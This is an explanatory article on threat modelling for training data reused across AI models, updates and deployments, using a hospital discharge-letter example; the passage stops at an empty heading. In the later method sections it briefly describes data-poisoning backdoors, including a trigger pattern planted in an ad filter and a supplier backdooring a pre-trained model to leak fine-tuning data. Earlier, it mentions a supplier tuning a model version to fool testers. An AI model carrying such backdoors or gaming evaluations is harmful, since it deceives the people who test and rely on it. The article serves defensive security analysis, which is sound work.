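# Threat modelling for data reused across model training, updates and changing contexts

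## What threat modelling is and how AI systems reuse data

Threat modelling is a way of finding security and privacy problems in a system and deciding what to do about them. A team describes the system, asks how it could fail or be attacked, and chooses a response to each problem. The resulting threat model is a structured record of what the team wants to protect, who might harm it and how, and the chosen responses. Software developers usually do this work at the design stage, when changes are still easy to make.

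Threat modelling was developed for ordinary software, in which a program reads from a database kept in one place. Generative AI models, which produce text, images or other content resembling the data they learned from, may use the same data in several ways. A developer may train a model on a set of records, train a later version on the same records, and then use them again to adapt a second model, answer questions or test the results. Each use after the first is a reuse, and a dataset used by more than one team, model or organisation is shared data.

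### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a security consultant who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, organises the work around four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why they are worded as they are. The first is "What are we working on?", which teams usually answer with a sketch. Asking "What are we building?" instead would bring in everything the team has already built, including parts that are now hard to change. The second, "What can go wrong?", is phrased so that people can list problems without first arguing over what counts as a threat.

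"What are we going to do about it?" has four possible answers for each problem. The team can mitigate it (add a control), eliminate it (remove its cause), accept it, or transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents the company never uses again. Securing them is a large burden, so it makes sense to stop collecting them. The last question, "Did we do a good job?", covers both whether the work was effective and whether it was worth the time.

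Pulivarti, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Threat Modeling the Genomic Data Sequencing Workflow*, apply the four questions to a laboratory that sequences DNA and sends the results to a research partner. Their draft, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a useful example here because the asset most worth protecting is a dataset. They treat the questions as a loop because, while listing what could go wrong, they sometimes found that their description of the system lacked detail.

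A threat is an event or circumstance that could do harm, while a risk is a measure of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be for a particular organisation. An attack that blocks access to data could be serious for urgent disease surveillance but minor for an agricultural researcher. Two organisations that share a dataset can therefore share a list of threats, but each has to rank them for itself.

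### Assets, adversaries and diagrams

An asset is anything worth protecting. In the sequencing example, both organisations ranked the store of genomic data first, and the laboratory ranked its expensive sequencing machine close behind.

An adversary is a person or group who might attack an asset. Adversaries may be outsiders, or insiders who have legitimate access because their jobs require it (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, *Threat Modeling*, Microsoft, 2006). For generative AI, NIST (2025) classifies attackers by what they can control or reach: some of the training data, the ability to send queries to the model, the documents the model reads while answering, or the model's parameters. This is easier to work with than motive, because an analyst can usually establish who is able to edit a dataset but can only guess who would want to.

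To answer the question about what they are working on, most teams draw a data flow diagram. It has four types of element:

- a process, which is any running program;
- a data store, such as a file or database;
- a data flow, drawn as an arrow, which is data moving between the other elements;
- an external entity, which is a person or system outside the team's control.

Analysts mark trust boundaries on the diagram with dotted lines. Shostack (2017), in *Threat Modeling*, defines a trust boundary as the edge of what you directly control. Hernan and colleagues define it more loosely, as the border between trusted and untrusted elements, and concede that it is perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. Flows that cross a boundary deserve the closest look. In the sequencing laboratory, one such flow was a permanently open connection that the manufacturer used to maintain the sequencing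 machine.

Hernan and colleagues also advise being suspicious of a diagram if data enters a store and never leaves. In their example, sales figures flowed into an analysis database but not out of it, because the customer had never mentioned who would read them. When data is shared, the flows missing from the diagram are often reuses. Even a complete diagram is fixed, and Pulivarti and colleagues themselves call such diagrams "static models".

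### STRIDE and LINDDUN

Two checklists help answer the question of what can go wrong. STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, covers security. Its name combines the initials of six types of threat, each of which violates a property that a secure system should have. The examples below follow those of Pulivarti and colleagues.

| STRIDE category | Meaning | Property lost | Example with a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
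| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | Logging on with a researcher's stolen password |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Integrity | Quietly editing a stored sequence to add disease-causing traits |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | Non-repudiation | Opening colleagues' data and later denying it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing restricted data | Confidentiality | Publishing a sequence that is a trade secret |
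| Denial of service | Blocking legitimate use | Availability | Flooding a network so that nobody can transfer the data |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining access beyond one's permissions | Authorisation | Using a flaw in a download portal to reach other researchers' data |

Not every STRIDE category applies to every element. Under Hernan and colleagues' scheme, data flows and data stores face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, external entities face spoofing and repudiation, and processes face all six threats. An analyst can therefore easily estimate the number of combinations to consider. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a small company's system for turning customer emails into market reports. It has 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities, which gives 166 combinations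 (60 + 21 + 81 + 4). Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues also judge STRIDE insufficient by itself for risks specific to generative AI.

LINDDUN, from the Belgian university KU Leuven, does the same for privacy, with seven categories. The definitions below follow NIST's *Appendix C*. The examples of linking, identifying, data disclosure and unawareness come from NIST's *Question 2*, which applies LINDDUN to a sequencing workflow one flow at a time. The examples for the other three categories are hypothetical.

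| LINDDUN category | Meaning | Example with a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Learning more about a person or group by connecting data items | Samples that enter storage during a study of one disease point to donors with that disease |
| Identifying | Learning who someone is when that is undesirable | A laboratory replaces names with codes, but the genome itself can still point to its owner |
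| Non-repudiation | Leaving a person unable to deny something about them | A signed entry proves that a donor joined a study they would rather not acknowledge |
| Detecting | Noticing that a person is involved | Someone works out that a neighbour's record is in a rare-disease dataset, without reading it |
| Data disclosure | An avoidable transfer of personal data across a boundary | A corrupted analysis tool leaks donors' data |
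| Unawareness and unintervenability | Giving people too little information or control | Donors do not understand what the analysis tools will do with their data |
| Non-compliance | Departing from law, standards or good practice | A laboratory keeps sequences past the agreed deletion date |

Non-repudiation appears in both tables, as a goal for security and a threat to privacy. A log that proves who opened a file is good security, but the same kind of proof can hurt a person who needs to be able to deny something. The more important difference is that a privacy threat does not need an attacker. NIST observes that the threat is sometimes the system itself, working as its designers intended.

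### One record's path through a generative AI pipeline

Suppose a hospital group gives discharge letters to a company building a model to help doctors draft such letters. One letter contains a patient's name and their diagnosis of a rare blood disorder.

During collection, the developer copies the letter into its own storage. Staff or software then clean and transform it, perhaps by removing the name and changing the format. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* recommends keeping a record of these changes, called lineage. The lineage and the record of where the data came from together make up the letter's provenance. At least three versions now exist: the hospital's original, the raw copy and the cleaned copy. The cleaned copy may still identify the patient, since a rare diagnosis, a town and an admission date can be enough.

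Pre-training is the long opening stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a huge body of text. The training software compares the model's predictions with the letter's actual wording and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The finished model may be able to recite parts of the letter, because models sometimes memorise training text, even though the letter isn't stored as a separate record that someone could look up. The software also saves checkpoints during training, which are versions of the model that may each carry some trace of the letter. According to Google, most checkpoints are temporary, although developers do start later training runs from them.

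The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The developer pairs a doctor's notes with the finished letter as the ideal answer. This creates another, rearranged copy of the letter, which is then used to train a new set of weights. According to NIST's outline of how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, pre-training used a large quantity of low-quality text and fine-tuning used a small quantity of high-quality examples. One letter is therefore a far larger share of a fine-tuning set than of a pre-training set.

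In preference training, people compare several of the model's answers and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The letter can enter this stage as part of a prompt, or because an answer repeats some of it. The comparisons then form a new dataset that contains passages copied from the letter. The reward model learns from these passages directly and the main model indirectly. OpenAI, for example, did not release its reward model, so an inventory of published models would miss it.

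In retrieval, the hospital loads its letters into a searchable store. Software cuts each letter into passages and turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a computer search by meaning. When a doctor asks a question, the system fetches the closest passages and gives their text to the model with the question. This copies and transforms the letters but does not change the model's weights.

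The developer may use the letter as a test case for evaluation, which requires another copy. Testing does not itself change the model's weights, but the scores help the developer choose which checkpoint to release and what data to add next, so the letter still has some influence.

After the model is released, the doctor's question, the fetched passage and the model's answer may go into a log. Google warns that applications can store such exchanges, that some developers keep them to refine the model, and that the company hosting the model may keep its own logs. The patient's diagnosis is then in a file that nobody thinks of as a medical record. If the developer trains on the log, the next model is trained on the letter's contents again, perhaps as a paraphrase that nothing links to the original. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, asks organisations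 to give new data and user feedback the same protection as training data.

Real systems do not always follow this order. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026), which extends LINDDUN to generative AI, notes that a company may deploy a pre-trained model without fine-tuning it. Either way, the letter leaves behind derived artefacts, meaning things made from the data that may still carry its content or influence: weights, embeddings, comparisons and logs.

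### Kinds of reuse

In the simplest form of reuse, the developer trains a later version of the same model on the old letters plus some new ones. Both versions may be in service for a while.

A developer may also use the same letters for a second model, either by training it on them from scratch or by building it on top of the first model, in which case it inherits whatever the first one learned. NIST describes it as common for a few general-purpose models to support a wide range of applications. According to the NSA guidance, bad data can compromise the model trained on it and any further models built on that model.

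Data may change roles, for instance from training material to retrieval document or test case, and this changes which protections are available. Software can check a doctor's permissions before fetching a letter, but it has no comparable check for what a model has memorised. Roles can also interfere with each other. If the same letter is used for both training and testing, the model's test score may overstate its ability.

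Finally, a different organisation may take over the data. NIST notes that separate organisations often handle collection, training, deployment and application-building. Each may see only its own part. Google advises keeping a model trained on one customer's data exclusive to that customer. One project can involve several kinds of reuse at once, as when a hospital fine-tunes a supplier's model on the hospital's letters and the supplier keeps the logs.

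The usual advice about scope is less suited to reused data. Shostack wants each team to analyse the part it is working on, because that is the part it can change, and is wary of analyses that take in ever larger systems. This is sensible for ordinary software. But Hernan and colleagues warn that threats frequently appear only when systems are connected, since connecting them tends to break the assumptions behind each one. Reusing data connects systems in this way. The hospital's archive may have been safe on the assumption that only clinicians read it, and the developer's training run on the assumption that its input held nothing private. Somebody needs to be responsible for the data across all its uses, in addition to the teams that look after each system.

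### What the analyst is protecting

Confidentiality means that only the intended people can access the data. When data is reused, confidentiality must also cover anything derived from the files, because a model that reproduces a letter from its training data discloses it just as a stolen disk would.

Integrity means that only authorised people change the data, and only in appropriate ways. It matters more than usual here because models learn their behaviour from data, so anyone who can alter that data can alter what the model does. Availability, the third property in most security textbooks, is less of a concern because reuse tends to create more copies.

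The remaining concern is whether data is used only for agreed purposes. The NSA guidance uses a definition of data security that covers protection from unauthorised use as well as unauthorised access and modification. Google adds that training on people's data without proper consent can force a developer to retrain or retire a model. Suppose the company in the example trained a second model on the discharge letters, to predict what patients will cost an insurer. Nobody outside the company has seen the letters and nobody has altered them, so confidentiality and integrity are intact. But the hospital agreed to a tool for drafting letters, and the patients may not know that either model exists. An analyst using only STRIDE could easily miss this problem. In LINDDUN it falls under unawareness, and probably non-compliance too.

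## How a dynamic threat model differs from a static one

A static threat model describes one design of a system and is valid only until that design changes. A dynamic threat model adds a history of how people have used and released the data, and the team re-evaluates the model whenever a defined change occurs. Both can use the same diagrams and checklists.

### Assumptions that reuse breaks

A static threat model of the hospital's discharge letters would rest on five assumptions. Few teams would write them down, because they are roughly true of an ordinary database.

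A static threat model assumes that the system's design stays the same. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that developers keep updating models, revising prompts and adding tools and documents, and that a defence which works at launch may weaken after such a change. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) points out that updates often spread automatically without manual review, and that user feedback can flow back into the training data. A hospital that rents its model from a supplier may not be able to tell that the model has changed. In the worst case that *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) considers, a supplier tunes a new version to give the old answers to the questions a tester is likely to ask, and the tester cannot detect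 the change even with unlimited queries.

A static threat model also rests on the assumption that data stays where it is stored. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) traces how an attacker's control passes from one asset to the next. An attacker who controls a training dataset gains influence over the resulting model, though usually less than they had over the data. Confidential information can leak along the same path, as when a model recites part of a letter from its training data.

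Deleting a letter from an ordinary database removes it, at least once the backups expire. If a model has been trained on the letter, artefacts derived from it remain after the deletion. Batzolis and colleagues note that even the weights of a retired model may contain extractable data.

Access control becomes less reliable too. A database checks permissions on each request, so only people with permission can read the letters. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Security*, suggest what they call a crude heuristic, which is to assume that somebody can induce a model to reveal any private data it was trained on. On that view, everyone who can query the model is a possible reader. Even in retrieval, they expect permission checks to be hard to apply, because users' requests are so open-ended that nobody can say in advance which documents a task will need.

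The last assumption is that past releases no longer matter. Fixing a security flaw in a website stops further losses through it, so an analyst of ordinary software can concentrate on the current configuration. But a hospital cannot recall a dataset or model weights that outsiders have copied, and those outsiders can combine their copy with whatever the hospital releases next.

### What a dynamic threat model tracks

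A dynamic threat model should let an analyst look up four things for any time *t*:

- the data and its derived artefacts, including which records went into each artefact;
- the model versions, meaning the saved state of each model after each training run, whether or not it is still in service;
- the deployment contexts, meaning who uses each model, for what purpose, with which permissions and connected to which other systems;
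- what an adversary already holds from earlier releases.

The first three can shrink as well as grow, since a developer can delete a file or shut down a service. What an adversary holds only grows. If *K*ₜ is everything an adversary holds after release *t*, and *R*ₜ is what that release put within their reach, then

*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ ∪ *R*ₜ

where ∪ means "combined with". To assess a new release, the analyst therefore has to ask what someone could learn from *R*ₜ and *K*ₜ₋₁ together. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, make a similar assumption about people who break into networks, which they call monotonicity: an attacker never gives up access once they have it. They admit that this does not always hold. It seems safer for data, because an administrator can cancel a stolen password but cannot make someone forget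 a diagnosis.

The analyst needs a separate *K* for each kind of adversary, since they hold different material. A former research partner may have the original letters, while a member of the public has only seen a chatbot's answers. Each *K* will be an estimate, because the hospital knows what it handed over but not what people kept.

Existing standards already cover much of the rest. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as European standard EN 304 223, requires version control and an inventory of assets and the connections between them. It also requires whoever controls the data to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. However, it has no provision for a record of what outsiders may have kept from earlier releases, so a team that follows the standard will probably still have to create one.

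### One analysis, regular reviews or a running history

Some teams analyse a system once, at design time. Others review it afresh every year or before every release, starting from the system as it stands that day. A team with a dynamic threat model carries a history forward from one analysis to the next, and reopens part of the analysis when a change trigger occurs. A change trigger is an event the team has defined in advance, such as a retraining run or a new group of users.

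| | One analysis at design time | Periodic fresh review | Dynamic threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The planned design | The system on the day of the review | The current system and the data's past uses |
| What reopens it | Usually nothing | The calendar or release schedule | A change trigger |
| What carries over | The original document | Often just the last list of threats | A log of uses, releases and recipients |
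| Earlier releases | Outside the analysis | Included if a reviewer remembers them | Checked alongside each new release |
| Deleted source data | Assumed gone | Assumed gone unless a copy turns up | Followed into the remaining artefacts |
| Main cost | A single round of work | Repeated work, even if little has changed | Constant record-keeping |
| Main weakness | Goes out of date without anyone noticing | Misses changes between reviews and risks from the past | Depends on complete records |

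Many companies do not review their threat models regularly. Security Compass, which sells threat modelling software, surveyed companies for *The 2025 state of threat modeling and security by design* (2025). Of those that did any threat modelling, 45% did it for every release, 18% did it yearly and 37% did it only once per product. The share that did it for every release ranged from 60% in financial services and insurance to 11% in the automotive industry. There is little other evidence to compare this with. The Dutch cyber security centre, NCSC (2025), found few studies of where, how and how often software projects use threat modelling.

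*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed when to update a risk model. They did not agree on how often, but generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt an update and that a fixed schedule alone was not enough. Such a schedule can leave a model out of date when things change quickly and waste effort when they don't. The workshop was about catastrophic misuse of AI, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, but the same problem arises with datasets. For example, a hospital that retrains its model every month and reviews it every January will put eleven versions into service between reviews.

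Jackson and colleagues also suggest recording each assumption with the evidence for it and the team's confidence in it. When new information arrives, the team can see which assumptions it undermines without repeating the whole analysis.

### A risk that only the history shows

Two data releases that each look safe can be unsafe together. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of two hospitals that publish anonymised discharge records. Both use *k*-anonymity, a technique that blurs details such as age and postcode until each record matches at least *k* − 1 others on those details. The diagnoses stay exact because researchers want to study them.

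In the original example the hospitals act independently. Suppose instead that one hospital group owns both, publishes the first hospital's table one year and the second's the next, and does a fresh review before each release. Its policy requires every patient to be indistinguishable from at least three others. Alice is 28 and has visited both hospitals with the same illness. Her employer knows her age, her postcode and that she went to both, and looks for her in the tables.

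| Release | Records that could be Alice's | Conditions in those records |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (two records) |
| Year two | 6 | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (two records), cancer (two records) |

The first review finds groups of at least four people and the second finds groups of at least six, so both releases are approved. But AIDS is the only condition listed for Alice's group in both tables, so an employer who kept the first table now knows why she went to hospital. Ganta and colleagues measure this risk using effective anonymity, the number of different conditions a person might have. Alice's is 3 in the first table and 4 in the second, but it falls to 1 when her employer combines them.

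The second review misses the problem because the first table is no longer part of the system under review. The group may even have taken it off its website. A dynamic threat model would still list the first table as something an adversary holds and treat the new release as a change trigger, so the analyst would compare the two tables before publication and find the overlap. A reviewer who remembered the first release could do the same, but may have left by then.

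Ganta and colleagues ran the same attack on two real census databases and found that *k*-anonymity and two of its refinements were vulnerable to it. An attacker may be able to do something similar with generative AI by comparing the answers of two model versions whose training data overlapped.

Keeping a history is of limited use in the original example if the hospitals are separate organisations, because neither has a record of the other's release. Ganta and colleagues expected it to become harder to keep track of everyone who publishes data about the same people. They recommend differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what an organisation releases. The guarantee holds whatever else the adversary knows, so a hospital can design its own release without knowing about everyone else's. It still needs to count its own releases, because the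 amounts each may reveal add up.

### Other meanings of "dynamic"

"Dynamic threat model" has no settled definition. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a model of how people attack an application built on a language model. An attacker sends a prompt, sees the response and uses it to improve the next attempt, while the defence can use earlier prompts to recognise the attacker. The paper's 279,000 attacks were collected through an online game in which players try to extract a password. Its model covers changes within one session, so it does not need a history of a dataset's uses over several years.

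Network security has an older, related idea called *dynamic risk assessment*, which *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) defines as evaluating the risk from ongoing attacks as reports of security events come in. Analysts can do this with a Bayesian attack graph, a diagram of the steps an attacker could take, in which each step's probability depends on the steps before it.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an attacker steals a researcher's login and, if they do, a 50% chance that they reach the letters. If there is no other route, a static analysis gives a risk to the letters of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. A dynamic analysis updates that risk to 50% if an alert then confirms that someone has stolen the login.

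Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that the network's layout and vulnerabilities stay fixed during the dynamic analysis, so the graph does not change. An analyst can account for a repaired flaw by setting its probability to zero, but must build a new graph to include a new machine or a newly discovered flaw. The method therefore handles new evidence about a fixed design, whereas the main difficulty with reused data is that the design and the data keep changing.

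*Continuous threat modelling*, which the security architect Izar Tarandach introduced at the software company Autodesk in 2018, is the method closest to dynamic threat modelling. *Continuous Threat Modeling*, a chapter in a 2020 O'Reilly book by Tarandach and Matthew Coles, presents it as suited to software that developers change all the time. Tarandach (2025), in *Continuous Threat Modeling*, describes the steps. The whole team first builds a baseline threat model. Developers then consider the security of every "story", a short description of a feature somebody wants. If a story raises a security issue, they either fix it and document the fix or pass it to a curator, who maintains the official threat model.

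This already provides a lasting record and a trigger, but the trigger is a planned piece of development work. If software retrains a model every month on the latest logs, there may be no story for a developer to consider. A team could adapt the method by treating each retraining run or data release as a story. This is probably the easiest route to a dynamic threat model for teams that already use the method.

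Others use similar terms more loosely. ISACA, a professional association, recommends "continuous threat modeling" but explains it as regular review and updating, which could mean only a yearly meeting. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) proposes using a language model to help keep an application's threat model up to date during development. When a supplier or colleague calls their threat model dynamic, it is worth asking what they record and what prompts them to revisit it.

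### Was threat modelling always iterative?

An experienced practitioner might object that the static threat model is a straw man, because good threat modelling was never a one-off exercise. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by 15 people including Shostack, Tarandach and Coles, supports this objection. It favours "continuous refinement over a single delivery" and a journey of understanding over a snapshot, and it treats the results as input to decisions after deployment.

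The objection is fair as a description of good practice, although the survey figures suggest that many companies fall short of it. But iteration alone does not solve the problem of reuse. According to the Manifesto, threat modelling should "follow design changes". Suppose the hospital retrains its model on another year of letters, using the same software and servers. The data flow diagram stays the same, so a team that reviews every design change could reasonably conclude that there is nothing to review, even though the new weights may have memorised different letters and outsiders may still have the old weights.

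A team can also improve its analysis of the current system every week and still have no list of what it released two years ago. The Manifesto doesn't prevent a team from keeping such a list or from treating retraining as a reason to reopen the analysis. A dynamic threat model is therefore better seen as a more specific form of iterative practice than as a replacement for it.

ETSI's standard describes threat modelling in both static and dynamic terms. It defines threat modelling as a process for finding and addressing threats to a system "during its design and development phases", which sounds like a one-off task. Yet provision 5.1.3-1 says that threat modelling "should include regular reviews and updates". The same provision says that developers and operators *shall* analyse threats and manage risks. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so the analysis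 is compulsory but the regular reviews are only recommended.

The next provision, 5.1.3-1.1, is stricter. It requires threat modelling to address any security risks that arise when someone adds or updates a setting or configuration option, at any stage of the system's life. This effectively makes a settings change a trigger for revisiting the threat model. But retraining on new records with the same settings would arguably not count, so an organisation could meet the standard's threat modelling requirements with a largely static document. An assessor who wants to know whether the threat model covers reuse has to ask separately.

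### When a static threat model is enough

Tarandach calls threat modelling expensive, and a dynamic threat model adds more work because somebody has to record every reuse. If they stop, the history becomes misleading, since a gap in the log looks the same as a period without reuse. A more detailed model also takes more work. Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme, which has 53 separate units to analyse, is demanding, and suggest that organisations adopt it gradually.

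A static threat model takes less work than a dynamic one and is easier to audit. An auditor can check whether a fixed document matches a fixed design. A record that changes every week is harder to approve, unless the team saves a dated copy at each decision. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend analysing a product once, by working out how each vulnerability could affect its AI assets, and then reusing the results to assess many different attacks. This saves a lot of work as long as the product stays the same.

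A static model is often sufficient for data that an organisation uses only once. Suppose the hospital trains one small model to sort its incoming post. The model runs on an internal machine that only the post room can use, nobody retrains it, and it keeps no logs. When the project ends, the hospital destroys the training copies, checkpoints and weights. A history of releases would be almost empty, and nearly all of the five assumptions hold. The exception is that post room staff can query the model, which the hospital can easily handle by adding them to the list of possible readers.

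People often think of a second use for data later. Muñoz-González and colleagues faced a similar choice with probabilities that change over days or weeks, and preferred to recompute their model after a change rather than make it more complicated. The hospital can likewise revise its static threat model when something changes, if it writes its assumptions at the top and names someone who would know if one of them stopped being true. It should also log what it releases, and to whom, from the beginning, because keeping the log takes little work while there are few entries and reconstructing it years later may be impossible.

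## Choosing a threat modelling method

A dynamic threat model sets out what to record and when to reassess, but the analyst still needs a method for finding threats each time. STRIDE and LINDDUN are the usual starting points. Both predate today's generative AI, and several research groups have since extended them or designed alternatives.

For reused data, a good method should treat derived artefacts such as weights and embeddings as assets, because otherwise the analysis covers only the original files. It should also help the analyst work out how damage to one artefact affects the next, and cover the organisations that supply or receive data and models. None of the methods below includes keeping a list of what outsiders hold from earlier releases, so the analyst has to add one.

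### Adding AI assets to the diagram

The simplest approach is to add AI assets to an ordinary data flow diagram. Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani did this for machine learning in STRIDE-AI (2021). According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, STRIDE-AI assigns assets to data collection, training and deployment. For each kind of asset, the analyst considers how it could fail and which security property the failure would violate. In the hospital example, cleaned letters that no longer match the originals would be an integrity failure, which STRIDE classes as tampering.

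Unlike plain STRIDE, STRIDE-AI gives a dataset and the model trained on it separate entries. But Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues class it as a method for traditional machine learning, so an analyst would probably have to add prompts and retrieved documents themselves. It also has no supporting software.

ThreatFinderAI, which Jan von der Assen and colleagues published in 2024, includes a software tool and was designed with generative AI in mind. The analyst draws the system using symbols for assets such as prompts and pre-trained models. The tool then suggests threats from published catalogues of attacks, and the analyst examines them using attack graphs and risk scenarios. A reused model appears on the diagram, but the analyst still has to find out what data went into it.

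### How control passes from data to models

The asset-centric method that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues developed at Intel is the most explicit about how one asset affects another. It has eight types of asset:

- inputs, meaning everything the model receives while in use, including retrieved documents;
- outputs, such as a drafted letter;
- output details, such as a confidence score or an explanation;
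- datasets, whether for training, testing or retrieval, including their labels and embeddings;
- model parameters, chiefly the weights;
- validation or monitoring criteria, such as the score a model must reach before release;
- validation or monitoring results, which can show an attacker where the model is weak;
- hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for the model, its data and its training.

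The analyst works out what an adversary could do to each asset. The method defines nine adversary capabilities, with four for confidentiality, four for integrity and one for availability. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Capability | What the adversary can do | Example with the discharge letters |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | Copy the full set of letters |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | Open the letters from one ward |
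| Indirectly inspect | Infer what it contains from its effects | Deduce a letter's contents from the model's answers |
| Monitor | Observe whether and how often a system uses it | Notice when a training run loads the letters |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part of it | Rewrite any letter in storage |
| Make limited changes | Change some of it, or change it only within limits | Alter a few letters subtly enough to pass a check |
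| Influence | Affect it through a related asset | Change a model by altering the letters it learns from |
| Contribute | Add to it without being able to read it | Submit a fake letter through an upload form |
| Withhold | Prevent others from using it | Delete the letters |

An adversary's capabilities usually weaken as they pass from one asset to another. Suppose a dataset combines letters from two hospitals, and an adversary can alter the first hospital's letters within limits but cannot see the second's. The adversary can then only contribute to the combined dataset. In the method's terms, even an adversary who can arbitrarily change a whole training dataset has only influence over the resulting model.

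Read access can also be indirect. A user of the finished model cannot open the training dataset, but can inspect it through what the model has memorised. An analyst can trace indirect access through each reuse, for instance from the letters to a model, then to the text it generates, and then to a second model.

Weak capabilities can still be dangerous. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, in a filter that blocks offensive advertisements. The attacker adds harmless advertisements containing a faint pattern to the training data, so the filter learns to associate the pattern with harmless advertisements. The attacker then puts the same pattern on an offensive one. The attacker only has to contribute to the dataset and make limited changes to an input, but must do both, so the attack fails if they cannot afford the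 advertising space.

The method also distinguishes lasting changes from temporary ones. If someone alters the letters in storage, the change affects every later use until the hospital restores an older copy. If they compromise the software that prepares letters during a single training run, the attack affects only the model from that run and leaves the stored letters intact. An analyst who finds tampering should therefore find out where it happened before deciding which models to distrust.

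### What can carry over to the next product

The Intel method produces a list of the capabilities that adversaries could gain over each asset in the product, and a list of known attacks with the minimum capabilities each requires. The analyst compares the two lists, and an attack is relevant if the adversary could gain every capability it requires. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have written software to do the comparison.

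The list of attacks does not depend on the product, so teams can share it. When researchers publish a new attack, an analyst adds its requirements to the list and checks them against the capabilities already recorded.

Many assets come from suppliers who do not disclose how they made them. For these, the analyst records what an adversary might have been able to do before the asset arrived and the reasons for believing it, such as provenance records, the supplier's reputation or the amount of outside research on a widely used model. This is better than assuming either that the supplier is trustworthy or that an adversary had complete control.

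If two products use the same pre-trained model, the team can reuse its security assumptions about how the supplier made the model. The team should record which version of the model those assumptions apply to, because the supplier's next release may include new data from a less reliable source. Assumptions about the hospital's own systems need more care, because one such as "only clinicians can add letters" may be true for the first product but not the second.

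The evidence for the method consists of worked examples by its designers, including a company's document retrieval system and a programming assistant. The examples do not compare the method's results with another method's. The method covers only confidentiality, integrity and availability, so, like STRIDE, it could miss the use of data for a purpose that nobody agreed to.

### Leakage between the organisations that build a model

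LINDDUN is the method for questions of consent and purpose, and Liao and colleagues extended it to generative AI in March 2026. They describe six attacker models, each a route by which private information can reach someone who should not have it. In the table below, an agent is software in which a model takes actions such as opening files or sending messages.

| Attacker model | Who gains information | What they may learn |
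|---|---|---|
| User-to-system leakage | The organisation running the system | What users type or upload, and personal traits inferred from it |
| System-to-user leakage | A user | Training data, other people's conversations or the developer's instructions |
| Pre-training-to-fine-tuning leakage | Whoever fine-tunes the model | Records from the pre-training data |
| System-to-agent leakage | Whoever supplied or compromised the underlying model | Fine-tuning data, or files that the application can open |
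| Agent-to-system leakage | Outside tools, other agents or attackers | Users' files and conversation histories |
| Residual leakage | Participants who share the computing work | Data recovered from intermediate results, such as embeddings |

Data can leak in either direction between the party that pre-trains a model and the party that fine-tunes it, a risk that is especially relevant to shared data. A model partly forgets its pre-training data as it learns new material, but carefully designed fine-tuning can recover some of the forgotten records. A company that pre-trains a model on the hospital's letters should therefore treat everyone allowed to fine-tune it as a possible reader of those letters.

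In the other direction, a malicious supplier can plant a backdoor in a pre-trained model before the hospital receives it. After the hospital fine-tunes the model on its letters, the backdoor makes those letters easier to reconstruct. Liao and colleagues include this under system-to-agent leakage, where an analyst looking for risks to fine-tuning data could easily miss it.

Researchers have studied these routes much less than leakage to users. The review by Liao and colleagues cites 26 papers on system-to-user leakage, but only two on leakage to the fine-tuning party and one on a supplier recovering fine-tuning data. These counts reflect how much researchers have studied each kind of leak, not how likely it is.

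To build the extension, the team combined this review with a case study. The paper gives the number of papers reviewed as 58 in one place and 65 in another. For the case study, three researchers applied ordinary LINDDUN to a chatbot that answers employees' questions about holidays and company policy. They found 127 privacy threats, and two industry practitioners checked the list. The team then added new threat types to three of LINDDUN's seven categories, along with 100 examples. Some of the new types concern the difficulty of seeing, correcting or erasing personal data in a trained model. Another covers intermediate data that someone could convert back into personal information.

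The researchers tested the extension on a more complex system, a multi-agent assistant that can book travel and write messages. They found 98 threats and did not need to add more threat types. Only nine of the threats depended on a type new to the extension, so a team that already uses LINDDUN can keep most of its existing analysis.

Liao and colleagues intend the extension for software engineers without specialist knowledge of generative AI, but they did not test whether such engineers could use it. Everyone who took part in the case studies was directly involved in the research. Their review also excluded papers on data poisoning (adding or altering training data to make the resulting model misbehave), so an analyst needs another method to cover tampering.

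### Catalogues of known attacks

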